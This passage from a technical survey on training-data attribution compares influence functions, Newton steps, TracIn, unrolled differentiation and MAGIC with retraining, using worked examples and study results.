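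The influence function can badly underestimate the effect of removing an extreme outlier. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) scattered 1,000 points around a line of slope $-1$ and added one point at $x = y = 1{,}000{,}000$. Removing that outlier changed the fitted slope from nearly 1 to nearly $-1$, but the influence function, if we ignore the intercept, predicts a change of about $-0.000000002$. The prediction is so small because the outlier pulls the line close enough to itself that its error almost vanishes. Its leverage is within about a billionth of 1. The influence function also ranked one of the ordinary points as the most influential.

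### Why effects do not add up

Researchers usually score a group by adding up its members' influences. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, whose mean is 5.2. Each 10 has an influence of 4.8, so removing both has a predicted effect of $-2 \times 4.8/5 = -1.92$. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true effect is $-3.2$. Leverage explains only part of this gap, because removing a single 10 lowers the mean by exactly 1.2, and two such effects sum to only $-2.4$.

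The rest of the gap arises because removing the second 10 has a larger effect than removing the first. The first removal lowers the mean from 5.2 to 4, and the second lowers it from 4 to 2. While one 10 remains, it hides much of the effect of losing the other, which statisticians call masking. Conversely, adding similar examples has diminishing returns. The first 10 raises the mean by 2, and the second raises it by only 1.2. Summed influences therefore tend to underestimate the effect of removing near-duplicates and overestimate the effect of adding them.

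For linear regression, Hu and colleagues derive the exact effect of removing any group:

$$\theta_{-S} - \hat\theta = A^{-1} X_S^\top (I - M)^{-1} r_S, \qquad M = X_S A^{-1} X_S^\top.$$

Here the rows of $X_S$ are the features of the removed examples, and $r_S$ lists the model's errors on them. The diagonal entries of $M$ are their leverages. The other entries, the cross-leverages $h_{ij}$, measure how much the prediction for example $i$ rises when the target of example $j$ rises by 1. Setting $M$ to zero gives the sum of the influences, and keeping only its diagonal gives the sum of the exact effects of removing each example alone. The inverse expands into $I + M + M^2 + \dots$, where each further term adds the next order of the Taylor series.

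If the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, removing all of them has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one. For the two tens, $c = 2$ and $h = \tfrac15$, so the factor is 2.67, and the effect grows from $-1.2$ for removing one to $-3.2$ for removing both. The factor grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, which happens when hardly any other data determine the same direction as the copies.

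Hu and colleagues call this amplification and describe an opposite effect, cancellation. Removing example $j$ changes the model's error on example $i$ from $r_i$ to $r_i + h_{ij} r_j/(1-h_{jj})$. If the error changes sign, also removing $i$ can undo part of the effect of removing $j$, even though removing either example alone moves the output in the same direction.

Amplification can reverse a ranking. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to six points: two at $(2, 3)$, two at $(1, 5)$ and two at $(1, -5)$. The slope is 1, and we want to find the two points whose removal lowers it most.

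| Pair removed | Summed influences | Summed exact single effects | Actual fall in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (1, 5) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| One (1, 5) and one (2, 3) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Both (2, 3) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two points at $(1, 5)$ have the largest individual effects by either measure, so choosing the top two selects the first pair. But the points at $(2, 3)$ have a larger $x$ and together account for two-thirds of the curvature, so the remaining data constrain the slope much less once both are removed.

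The approximation has often worked better on real data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained regularised logistic regressions on five data sets and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing many groups of similar examples, such as clusters or examples that share a feature value. The predicted effects were often far too small, but their Spearman rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

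Part of this agreement probably comes from the hundredfold range in group size, since larger groups tend to have larger predicted and actual effects. But the correlation was also between 0.77 and 0.86 for naturally occurring groups, each made up of the sentences one crowdworker had written for a language data set. Koh and colleagues could not explain why the predicted and actual rankings agreed so closely. Their theory does not guarantee this, and on synthetic data they constructed groups for which even the predicted sign was unreliable.

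Other corrections account for the curvature of the output. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move but expands the output to second order. This adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H_f\,\delta$ to the prediction, where $\delta$ is the estimated movement and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the output. For the loss on the data point 5, the predicted rise becomes $1.5 + \tfrac12(1.5)^2 = 2.63$, which is closer to the true rise of 4 but still too low because the estimated movement is too small.

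The new term contains a product for every pair of removed examples, so it reflects whether two examples have similar effects. Heo and colleagues tested it on six combinations of data and model, including a ResNet-9, and in all six it ranked groups substantially better than summed influences did. They also used it to choose instruction-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, penalising candidates that resembled examples already chosen. This gave the best result on five of seven tasks. In the same setting, choosing by ordinary influence did worse than choosing at random. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead avoid near-duplicates by picking at each step the example that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about a prediction.

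### The Newton step

The Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data, corrects the parameters for the whole group at once. If $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of example $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$, the estimate after removing $S$ is

$$\theta_N = \hat\theta + \Big(\sum_{i \notin S} H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} g_i.$$

For the two tens, the gradients add up to $-9.6$. The influence function divides this sum by the curvature of all five points, giving $-1.92$, while the Newton step divides it by the curvature of the three remaining points, giving $-3.2$. With squared error the Newton step is always exact, because the remaining loss is quadratic and one step reaches its minimum.

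For other losses, the curvature also changes as the parameters move, and the Newton step doesn't account for that change. In the earlier example with nine positive labels and one negative, where $\theta$ grows without bound after the removal, the Newton step predicts a rise of 1.11, barely better than the influence function's 1, because the curvature fades as $\theta$ grows. When the removal moves the parameters only a little, the fixed curvature is a good approximation, and deleting the examples' own contribution to the Hessian often matters more than correcting for the change in curvature. Koh and colleagues found the Newton step very accurate on most of their data sets, even where the influence function had large errors.

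The improvement requires more computation because the Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, while an influence function can reuse one for all of them. The Newton step's prediction for a group is also not the sum of its predictions for the individual examples, so one cannot find the most influential group by sorting individual scores.

### How the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins (ICML 2026) use local conditions to get much sharper error bounds than the older global conditions give. To measure the difference, they analysed logistic regression with $d$ independent Gaussian features and $n$ examples, where both $d$ and the number of removed examples $k$ are much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

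When the regularisation strength is chosen to suit prediction, at roughly $d/n$, the older bounds grow at least like $k^2 n/d^2$. For $k = 10$, $d = 100$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is about 1,000. Under the new analysis, the typical error for a random group is about $kd/n^2$, which here is one ten-millionth. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, but these can't explain a gap of ten orders of magnitude.

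The table gives the sizes of the errors in the parameters, again up to logarithmic factors. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove matching upper and lower bounds for each entry.

| Distance | Random group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(kd + k^2)/n^2$ |
| Influence function to Newton step | $\sqrt{kd}\,(k+d)/n^2$ | $(k^2 + \sqrt{k}\,d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

If the influence function's estimate differs from the Newton step's by much more than the Newton step's own error, that difference is approximately the influence function's error.

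The entries for random groups are easier to interpret as fractions of the true parameter movement. Each gradient has length about $\sqrt d$, and $k$ random gradients partly cancel, so their sum has length about $\sqrt{kd}$ and moves the parameters by about $\sqrt{kd}/n$. As a fraction of this movement, the influence function differs from the Newton step by about $d/n + k/n$, the average leverage plus the fraction of data removed. The relative error of the Newton step is about $\sqrt{kd}/n$. With 1,000 parameters and 10 removed examples, that is about a tenth of the influence function's error.

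For the worst group, if $k$ is much larger than $d$, both distances in the last column are about $k^2/n^2$, so the theorem no longer shows that the Newton step is better. Gaussian features are also a deliberately simple model of data. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar rates for other convex losses, and perhaps for deeper models, but they have proved the rates only for this case.

### Rescaling individual scores

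Adding up the Newton steps for single examples keeps much of the accuracy without a new inverse for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose this as a direct replacement for influence functions. In logistic regression it means dividing each influence by $1 - h_i$, where the leverage is now

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i,$$

with $p_i$ the predicted probability and $H$ the Hessian of the summed loss. The extra running time was negligible in their experiments.

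Both methods were tested against retraining on five tasks involving images, emails and sound recordings, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training data removed. The rescaled predictions were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On film reviews with 512 features, the two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, but ordinary influence became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. On dog and fish photographs, with more features than images, ordinary influence was accurate only under strong regularisation, which limits how much any example can change the Hessian.

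The correction matters for finding poisoned data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test photograph to the training set with the wrong label, such as a car labelled as a truck, and predicted how removing it would change the model's output for that photograph. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the effect, and the rescaled version came much closer. An attacker could exploit this underestimation by planting high-leverage examples whose influence scores look harmless.

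Rescaling still ignores interactions between examples. Its error bound requires different examples to have nearly unrelated gradients and Hessians. This often holds in high dimensions, but not for near-duplicates. For the two tens, rescaling gives $-2.4$, while the true effect is $-3.2$.

In their ICML paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins add a second factor, $n/(n-k)$, to account for the fraction of data removed. For large random groups, this reduces the error to that of the Newton step. Tests on synthetic data and film reviews confirmed the improvement. The factor suits large data sets with small leverages. In the example with the two tens, it overcorrects, changing $-2.4$ to $-4$, because the two corrections overlap when there are only five data points.

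### Searching for the worst group

Sometimes the task is to find a group of examples rather than to score a given one. An economist, for example, may want to know whether dropping a few households from a study would reverse its conclusion. Checking every group soon becomes impractical. At a microsecond each, checking all groups of 10 among 100 data points would take about 200 days. The usual shortcut is to estimate a group's effect by summing its members' influences, then choose the examples with the highest scores.

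Huang and colleagues tested whether such methods detect when dropping at most 1% of the data reverses the sign of a linear regression coefficient. They compared choosing the examples with the top influence scores, choosing those with the top exact individual effects, and a greedy search that repeatedly removes the example with the largest exact effect and refits the model. They counted a method as missing the reversal if the sign stayed the same after they dropped the examples it chose and refitted the model.

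| Data | Points to drop | Coefficient before and after | Influence | Single effects | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | 1 to −1 | missed | found | found |
| Two separate clusters | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 to −0.99 | missed | missed | found |
| Bulk of data with little spread | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 to −1.04 | missed | missed | found |
| Gene activity in mice | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 to −0.003 | missed | missed | found |
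| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | 207.78 to −6.66 | missed | missed | found |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of 130 | −0.69 to 0.399 | found | found | found |

In the gene data, the two methods without refitting could drop up to 655 cells and still failed to reverse a sign that can be reversed by removing 172 well-chosen cells. Masking explains this kind of failure. Huang and colleagues prove that, as two neighbouring outliers move further from the other data, the effect of removing both does not shrink, but the effect of removing either one alone shrinks to zero because the other still holds the fitted line in place.

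The table doesn't show how often such failures happen, because Huang and colleagues were looking for them and thinned the house and sparrow data so that a few points made up about 1% of the data. They also report real data sets on which every method succeeded. The errors are still dangerous because a missed reversal makes a fragile result look robust. The greedy search took 76 seconds on 75,000 points with 50 features, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores.

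Greedy search can also miss the best group. In the six-point example, it first removes a point at $(1, 5)$, which has the largest single effect, and then one at $(2, 3)$. This lowers the slope by 0.86, but removing both points at $(2, 3)$ would have lowered it by 1. However, Huang and colleagues found no realistic data on which greedy search missed a reversal.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a single regression coefficient. After adjusting for any other features, the fall in the coefficient is a ratio,

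$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} c_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the example's feature times the amount by which its target exceeds the prediction, and $c_i$ is the square of the feature. Their algorithm starts with a guess $\eta$ for the largest possible ratio, selects the $k$ examples with the highest values of $w_i + \eta c_i$, and uses the ratio for that group as the next guess. For the six points, starting from $\eta = 0$, it first selects both points at $(1, 5)$, with a ratio of 0.8. With $\eta = 0.8$ the points at $(2, 3)$ score higher, and their ratio of 1 is the maximum.

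The algorithm found the best 100,000 examples among a million in under 200 milliseconds. Konrad and Kuschnig applied it to seven trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households. Removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change but often chose different observations. In a trial in Mongolia, it fell further behind in one direction because it could not undo an early choice.

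No comparable exact method exists for neural networks, because their effects do not reduce to such a ratio. Hu and colleagues found that, for a small network trained on handwritten digits, recomputing influence scores after each round of removals worked better than ranking the examples once. But recomputing the scores required repeated retraining, which influence functions were meant to avoid.

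## Training that stops early and differs from run to run

The influence function and the Newton step both compare two minima, one with the removed examples and one without. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) states that deep learning models rarely reach even moderately precise convergence. Where a run stops also depends on the random initial parameters and the order of the training data, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Several methods therefore follow the training run step by step.

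### TracIn's sum over steps

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, divides up the fall in a test loss over the course of training. In its ideal form, each step uses a single training example, and an example's score is the total fall in test loss during the steps that use it. The scores of all examples then add up to exactly the fall in test loss between the start and end of training. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters after $t$ steps, $\eta_t$ the learning rate (the size of the step) and $f$ the test loss. To first order, the score is

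$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t \,:\, z \text{ in use}} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t).$$

When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each gets $1/b$ of this credit. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first-order estimate for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the real change in test loss.

Keeping the parameters from every step is impractical, so the usual version adds up the products at a few saved checkpoints, as if training visited every example once between consecutive checkpoints. This also removes score differences that come only from the order of training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that two identical training examples almost certainly get different ideal scores, because training visits them at different times, but the same checkpoint score.

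Garima and colleagues did not design TracIn to estimate leave-one-out effects. They object to that target because deleting one of two copies of a training example may change nothing even when the pair matters a great deal. Using TracIn scores to predict the effect of removal can give badly wrong answers. For example, suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and gradient descent on their average loss starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of ½. The output is the estimate $\theta$. Removing the 10 sets its weight to zero and leaves the other three weights at ¼.

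| Steps | Estimate on all four | Actual change without the 10 | TracIn's sum | Unrolled derivative | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | −1.78 | −2.25 | −1.63 | −1.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | −2.06 | −3.94 | −1.66 | −1.56 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −2.01 | −8.50 | −1.51 | −1.50 |
| Limit | 4 | −2 | none | −1.5 | −1.5 |

(The first change was −1 when the same example appeared earlier, because there the remaining loss was divided by three instead of four. At a minimum this makes no difference, but when training stops early, rescaling the loss changes how far each step goes.)

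As a prediction of what removing the 10 would do, TracIn's sum is exact after one step but four times too large after ten. It still correctly describes the training run. Over the ten steps, the 10 raised the estimate by a total of 8.5 and the other three numbers lowered it by 4.5, so it rose from 0 to 4. The prediction is wrong because the other numbers would have lowered the estimate much less if the 10 had been absent.

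Schioppa and colleagues identify the missing term in their Theorem 2. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to an extra weight $\varepsilon$ on example $z$, let $g_t$ be the gradient of its loss at step $t$ (or zero if the step does not use $z$), and let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the loss at that step. Then

$$r_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\, g_t \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t H_t r_t.$$

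The first sum is the same as TracIn's, except that TracIn multiplies each term by the output's gradient at that step instead of at the end of training. The second sum is the effect of each step's change on later steps. Once the extra weight has moved the parameters by $r_t$, every example's gradient is slightly different, and the next step changes by $-\eta_t H_t r_t$. The order of the steps matters because a change at the third step affects every step after it and a change at the last step affects none, but the first sum alone would be the same in any order.

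### Unrolled differentiation

Subtracting the formula for $r_t$ from the one for $r_{t+1}$ gives a recursion that starts from $r_0 = 0$:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

Computing $r_T$ this way is called unrolled differentiation. Each step multiplies the existing displacement by $I - \eta_t H_t$ and adds a new contribution from the example. For the four numbers, $H = 1$ and $\eta = \tfrac12$, so each step halves the existing displacement before adding to it. The derivative takes the values 5, 6.5, 6.75 and 6.63 in the first four steps and converges to 6, the ordinary influence of the 10.

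The recursion doesn't require inverting the Hessian or training to a minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it can run alongside training, because it needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, and its memory use stays constant. However, each pass follows only one training example or one fixed group of examples. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that unrolling can also capture the effects of batch order.

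A less compute-intensive method called SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), splits training into segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. It did better than influence functions for models trained for only a few steps. It also did well for models trained on one data set and then another. Influence functions cannot distinguish the two stages, so the comparison had to pool both data sets when applying them.

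### When the recursion settles at the influence function

Near the end of a long run, $H_t$ and $g_t$ hardly change, so the recursion along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ becomes $r \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\, r - \eta g$, where $g$ is the component of the example's gradient in that direction. There are four cases when the learning rate $\eta$ is small.

| Curvature λ | Gradient component g | Displacement r |
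|---|---|---|
| Positive | Any | Settles at $-g/\lambda$ |
| Zero | Zero | Keeps its current value |
| Zero | Not zero | Grows steadily without limit |
| Negative | Not zero | Grows exponentially |

The first case is the influence function. Theorem 2 of Mlodozeniec and colleagues turns this picture into a proof for training with random batches. It assumes the following:

- The example's gradient and the Hessian of the training loss are bounded and do not change too abruptly.
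- The learning rates add up to infinity, so training can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, so the noise from random batches dies out.
- The parameters and the derivative $r_t$ stay bounded.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component along flat directions.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, gradient descent in tiny steps converges uniformly and fast enough that the distance still to go, added up over time, is finite.

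If the run approaches a local minimum, $r_t$ then approaches $-H^+ \nabla L(z, \theta)$, where $H^+$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, plus a vector in the Hessian's null space, the set of exactly flat directions. This extra vector corresponds to the second row of the table. It depends on the training path and may not converge. In generalised linear models such as logistic regression, it is zero.

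The theorem does not cover runs that approach a saddle point, where the derivative should diverge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues see this as a limitation of defining influence by a derivative.

The theorem does not require convexity and, like Schioppa and colleagues' result on stationary points, allows many minima, but its conditions on training are stricter. At learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\lambda$ takes about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to settle. For $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0134$, the median among the near-zero eigenvalues in the ResNet-50 described earlier, that is about 7,500 steps, and flatter directions take longer. If a run stops sooner, the components along these directions stay well below the large values that the inverse Hessian assigns to them.

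In a small network that predicts concrete strength from the UCI Concrete data, the correlation between the unrolled predictions and the influence function's predictions rose to about 90% late in training, and was higher for smaller learning rates. The output's gradient had only a tiny component in the null space, so the part that influence functions leave out barely mattered. But this correlation only compares the two predictions with each other, and both could differ from the result of retraining.

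### How fast two runs drift apart

The last row of the table matters during training too, since networks spend much of it in regions where some curvature is negative. To see how far apart two runs can get, let $d_t$ be the distance between their parameters after $t$ steps, when one run trains on the original loss and the other gives an example extra weight $\varepsilon$. Suppose the extra weight changes the gradient by at most $C\varepsilon$, and the gradients at two points differ by at most $A$ times the distance between them. Then

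$$d_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta_t A)\, d_t + \eta_t C\varepsilon.$$

Applying this inequality at every step compounds the factor $1 + \eta_t A$. With $S$ for the sum of all the learning rates, Schioppa and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives the bound

$$d_T \le C\varepsilon\, S \left(1 + e^{2AS}\right).$$

The exponential makes this bound very loose when the curvature is positive. For ten steps on the four numbers, the bound allows a drift of more than 270,000, while the actual drift is 2. The bound is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, so after any fixed number of steps, a small enough change in weight has a nearly linear effect. The range of weight changes for which this is true can shrink as training continues, but removing an example always requires a change of $1/n$.

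Schioppa and colleagues measured the drift in BERT, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and in a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Starting from an intermediate checkpoint, they continued training with and without extra weight on 16 examples, keeping the batch order and all other random choices the same. The distance between the two runs grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the fitted exponent was between 30 and 130, depending on the extra weight. At the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ used to train BERT, the distance would double every 500 to 2,300 steps.

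They then tested whether influence scores predict the effect of reducing a training example's weight. For each of 32 training examples, they continued training with slightly less weight on that example and recorded the change in loss on 16 test examples after every step. With BERT, the scores predicted these changes well for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. With the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. Using three checkpoints instead of one did not help TracIn. BERT's correlation also fell more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser normally used for such models.

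In this experiment, inverse-Hessian scores computed with the conjugate gradient method had no predictive power at any step, because the method assumes that all curvatures are positive. Switching to the conjugate residual method, which doesn't assume this, fixed the problem.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict the effects of only a limited number of training steps. They suggest using the scores for short interventions. For example, correcting the labels of influential examples and fine-tuning on them for up to 50 steps fixed many more of BERT's errors than fine-tuning on random relabelled examples. But all their scores came from checkpoints saved before the extra training. The experiment therefore shows that such scores become less reliable as training continues, but not that a derivative taken along the whole run would also fail.

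### Noisy tests or failed predictions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a different explanation for poor results in leave-one-out tests, which they summarise as "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Because training is random, they treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. In their view, an attribution method should predict how this distribution changes when an example is removed, which they call distributional training-data attribution.

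Removing one example from a large data set barely shifts the distribution of outputs across training runs, so comparing single runs mostly measures noise. Suppose a method predicts every average effect perfectly, but the standard deviation of outputs between runs is ten times that of the true effects between examples. With $m$ retraining runs per example, the correlation between predicted and measured effects would be $1/\sqrt{1 + 100/m}$, which is 0.10 for one run, 0.71 for 100 and 0.89 for 400.

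In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiment on the concrete data, the correlation between unrolled predictions and leave-one-out retraining was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The original and retrained models used different seeds, so the agreement did not come from matching their random choices. According to the poster for the same work, influence functions had poor leave-one-out results in earlier studies because those studies used too few samples.

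Schioppa and colleagues fixed every random choice, so noise cannot explain the fading they observed. The two results are still compatible, because small differences can make two individual runs diverge even when the average over many runs shifts smoothly and predictably.

Averaging over runs does not always make the derivative accurate. In the loss with two wells, the few pairs of runs that ended in different wells caused two-thirds of the change in the average. The derivative along each run misses these jumps, so averaging it over a million seeds would still give only a third of the true change. The concrete experiment suggests that such jumps mattered little in one small network, but larger networks, where runs drift apart over many more steps, could behave differently.

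The distributional view also shows effects that don't show up in the average. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the training data twice, once by their effect on the mean and once by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their members for the concrete data and 11% for handwritten digits. Influence functions captured changes in variance less well than unrolled differentiation did.

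### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom instead ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. For a random output $f$ and a prediction $\hat f$, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat f - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f).$$

No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it comes from the randomness of training. Fixing the initial parameters and the data order makes the variance zero, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

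Their method, MAGIC, computes the derivative of the output through the whole run exactly, working backwards. For plain gradient descent, it starts with $\Delta_T = \nabla f(\theta_T)$ and repeats

$$\Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \Delta_{t+1}.$$

At each step, the backward pass adds $-\eta_t\, g_t^\top \Delta_{t+1}$ to the score of every example in the batch. It gives the same result as the forward recursion, but it scores all the training examples for one output, while a forward pass scores one training example for any number of outputs. Because the backward pass uses the parameters in reverse order, MAGIC stores the parameters from a few steps and recomputes the rest. In practice, each test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test example, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, far less than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the running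 time of those methods hardly rises with more test examples.

The derivative is useful only if it changes gradually with the weights. In ordinary training it often doesn't, so Ilyas and Engstrom modified the training. Their ResNet-9, for example, pools features with a log-sum-exp, a smooth substitute for the maximum. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this ignores the influence of the data used in those steps.

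When a random 1% of the data was removed and the ResNet-9 was retrained with the same random choices, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual test losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the removed share rose to 20%, where the effect of the data weights is no longer close to linear.

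So a first-order prediction can still be accurate despite drift if the derivative follows the actual training run. But the ResNet-9 trained for only 600 steps, and the language models in these tests started from pretrained weights.

### Learning rates, optimisers and the length of the run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of trajectory-based attribution depends on the training set-up in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed an example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the change in loss with its first-order estimate. Earlier formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), although most modern models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example alters both averages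 and, through them, later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a recursion that includes these effects. The table gives rank correlations with the true changes for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD recursion | AdamW recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
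| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimiser helped in every case, but lowering the learning rate often helped as much or more. In the networks trained on digits, the estimates were also better when the removed example was used later in training. With only a few steps left, they ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. The effects of learning rate and timing both fit the bound on drift, which grows with the sum of the remaining learning rates.

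The same trade-off appeared when Deng and colleagues used the estimates to choose training data during a run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. The best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$.

### MAGIC on models learning arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* tested MAGIC on a much longer run. It trained language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mix of half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The test was 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying, an order missing from the training data. The larger model learned to solve all 200.

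The backward pass failed numerically for the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. The vector $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, which would exceed the largest 32-bit number after roughly 20,000 steps if it started near 1. Infinite or undefined values made up 44.7% of the scores for blocks of training text, and some finite scores were as large as $10^{30}$. A derivative of that size could not predict a realistic change in loss, even without the overflow.

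Limiting the length of $\Delta_t$ at each step made all the scores finite. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, and neither differed significantly from zero. With 12 retrained models per seed, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The limit also changes the derivative, so these scores are no longer MAGIC's exact scores.

Short stretches of training gave much better results. *MathaMAGICal* restarted the larger model from each of four checkpoints, trained it for 100 more steps and attributed only those steps. It then repeated each stretch 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

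| Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The lowest score came from the stretch where the skill was just appearing. In two other 100-step stretches of 152M models, gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint reached only 0.21 and 0.13.

Accuracy fell quickly as the stretches got longer. In the smaller model, with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches gave better accuracy, but they usually came with fewer steps, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of batch size and step count.

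Whether the method works at all can depend on one constant in the optimiser. AdamW divides by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient. The slope of this square root is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which is infinite at $v = 0$. A smoother version divides by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon_{\text{root}}}$, so that for $\epsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-6}$ the slope is never above 500. In the 86M model, the choice of constant had these effects:

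| $\epsilon_{\text{root}}$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-finite scores |
| 10⁻⁶ | LDS of 0.96 |
| 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² | Model solves none of the 200 problems |

The first two results come from short stretches of training and the last from full runs. A large constant probably prevents learning because it shrinks the steps of parameters with small gradients. With $\epsilon_{\text{root}} = 10^{-4}$, a parameter whose gradient is typically 0.0001 moves about a hundredth as far per step as it would under ordinary AdamW. In *MathaMAGICal*, no tested setting both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

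Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks under a different batch size, optimiser or constant, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Between different seeds, they were between 0.00 and 0.08. Broader patterns did carry over, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. After all the worked examples were removed, the model trained for eight passes over the remaining data and solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 of 200 after random blocks were removed.

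Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would predict the average effect of removing data. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.08, then averages over two separate sets of 100 seeds should have a correlation of about 0.9. Each average would require 100 training runs and, for every test output, a backward pass through each run. If the true correlation is instead zero, which is the other end of the measured range, no number of seeds would produce a stable ranking of individual blocks.

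## Testing attributions against retraining

A comparison with retrained models measures the combined error from all these assumptions, plus any noise in the retraining. The studies that first reported large failures could not separate these two sources of error.

### The fragility debate

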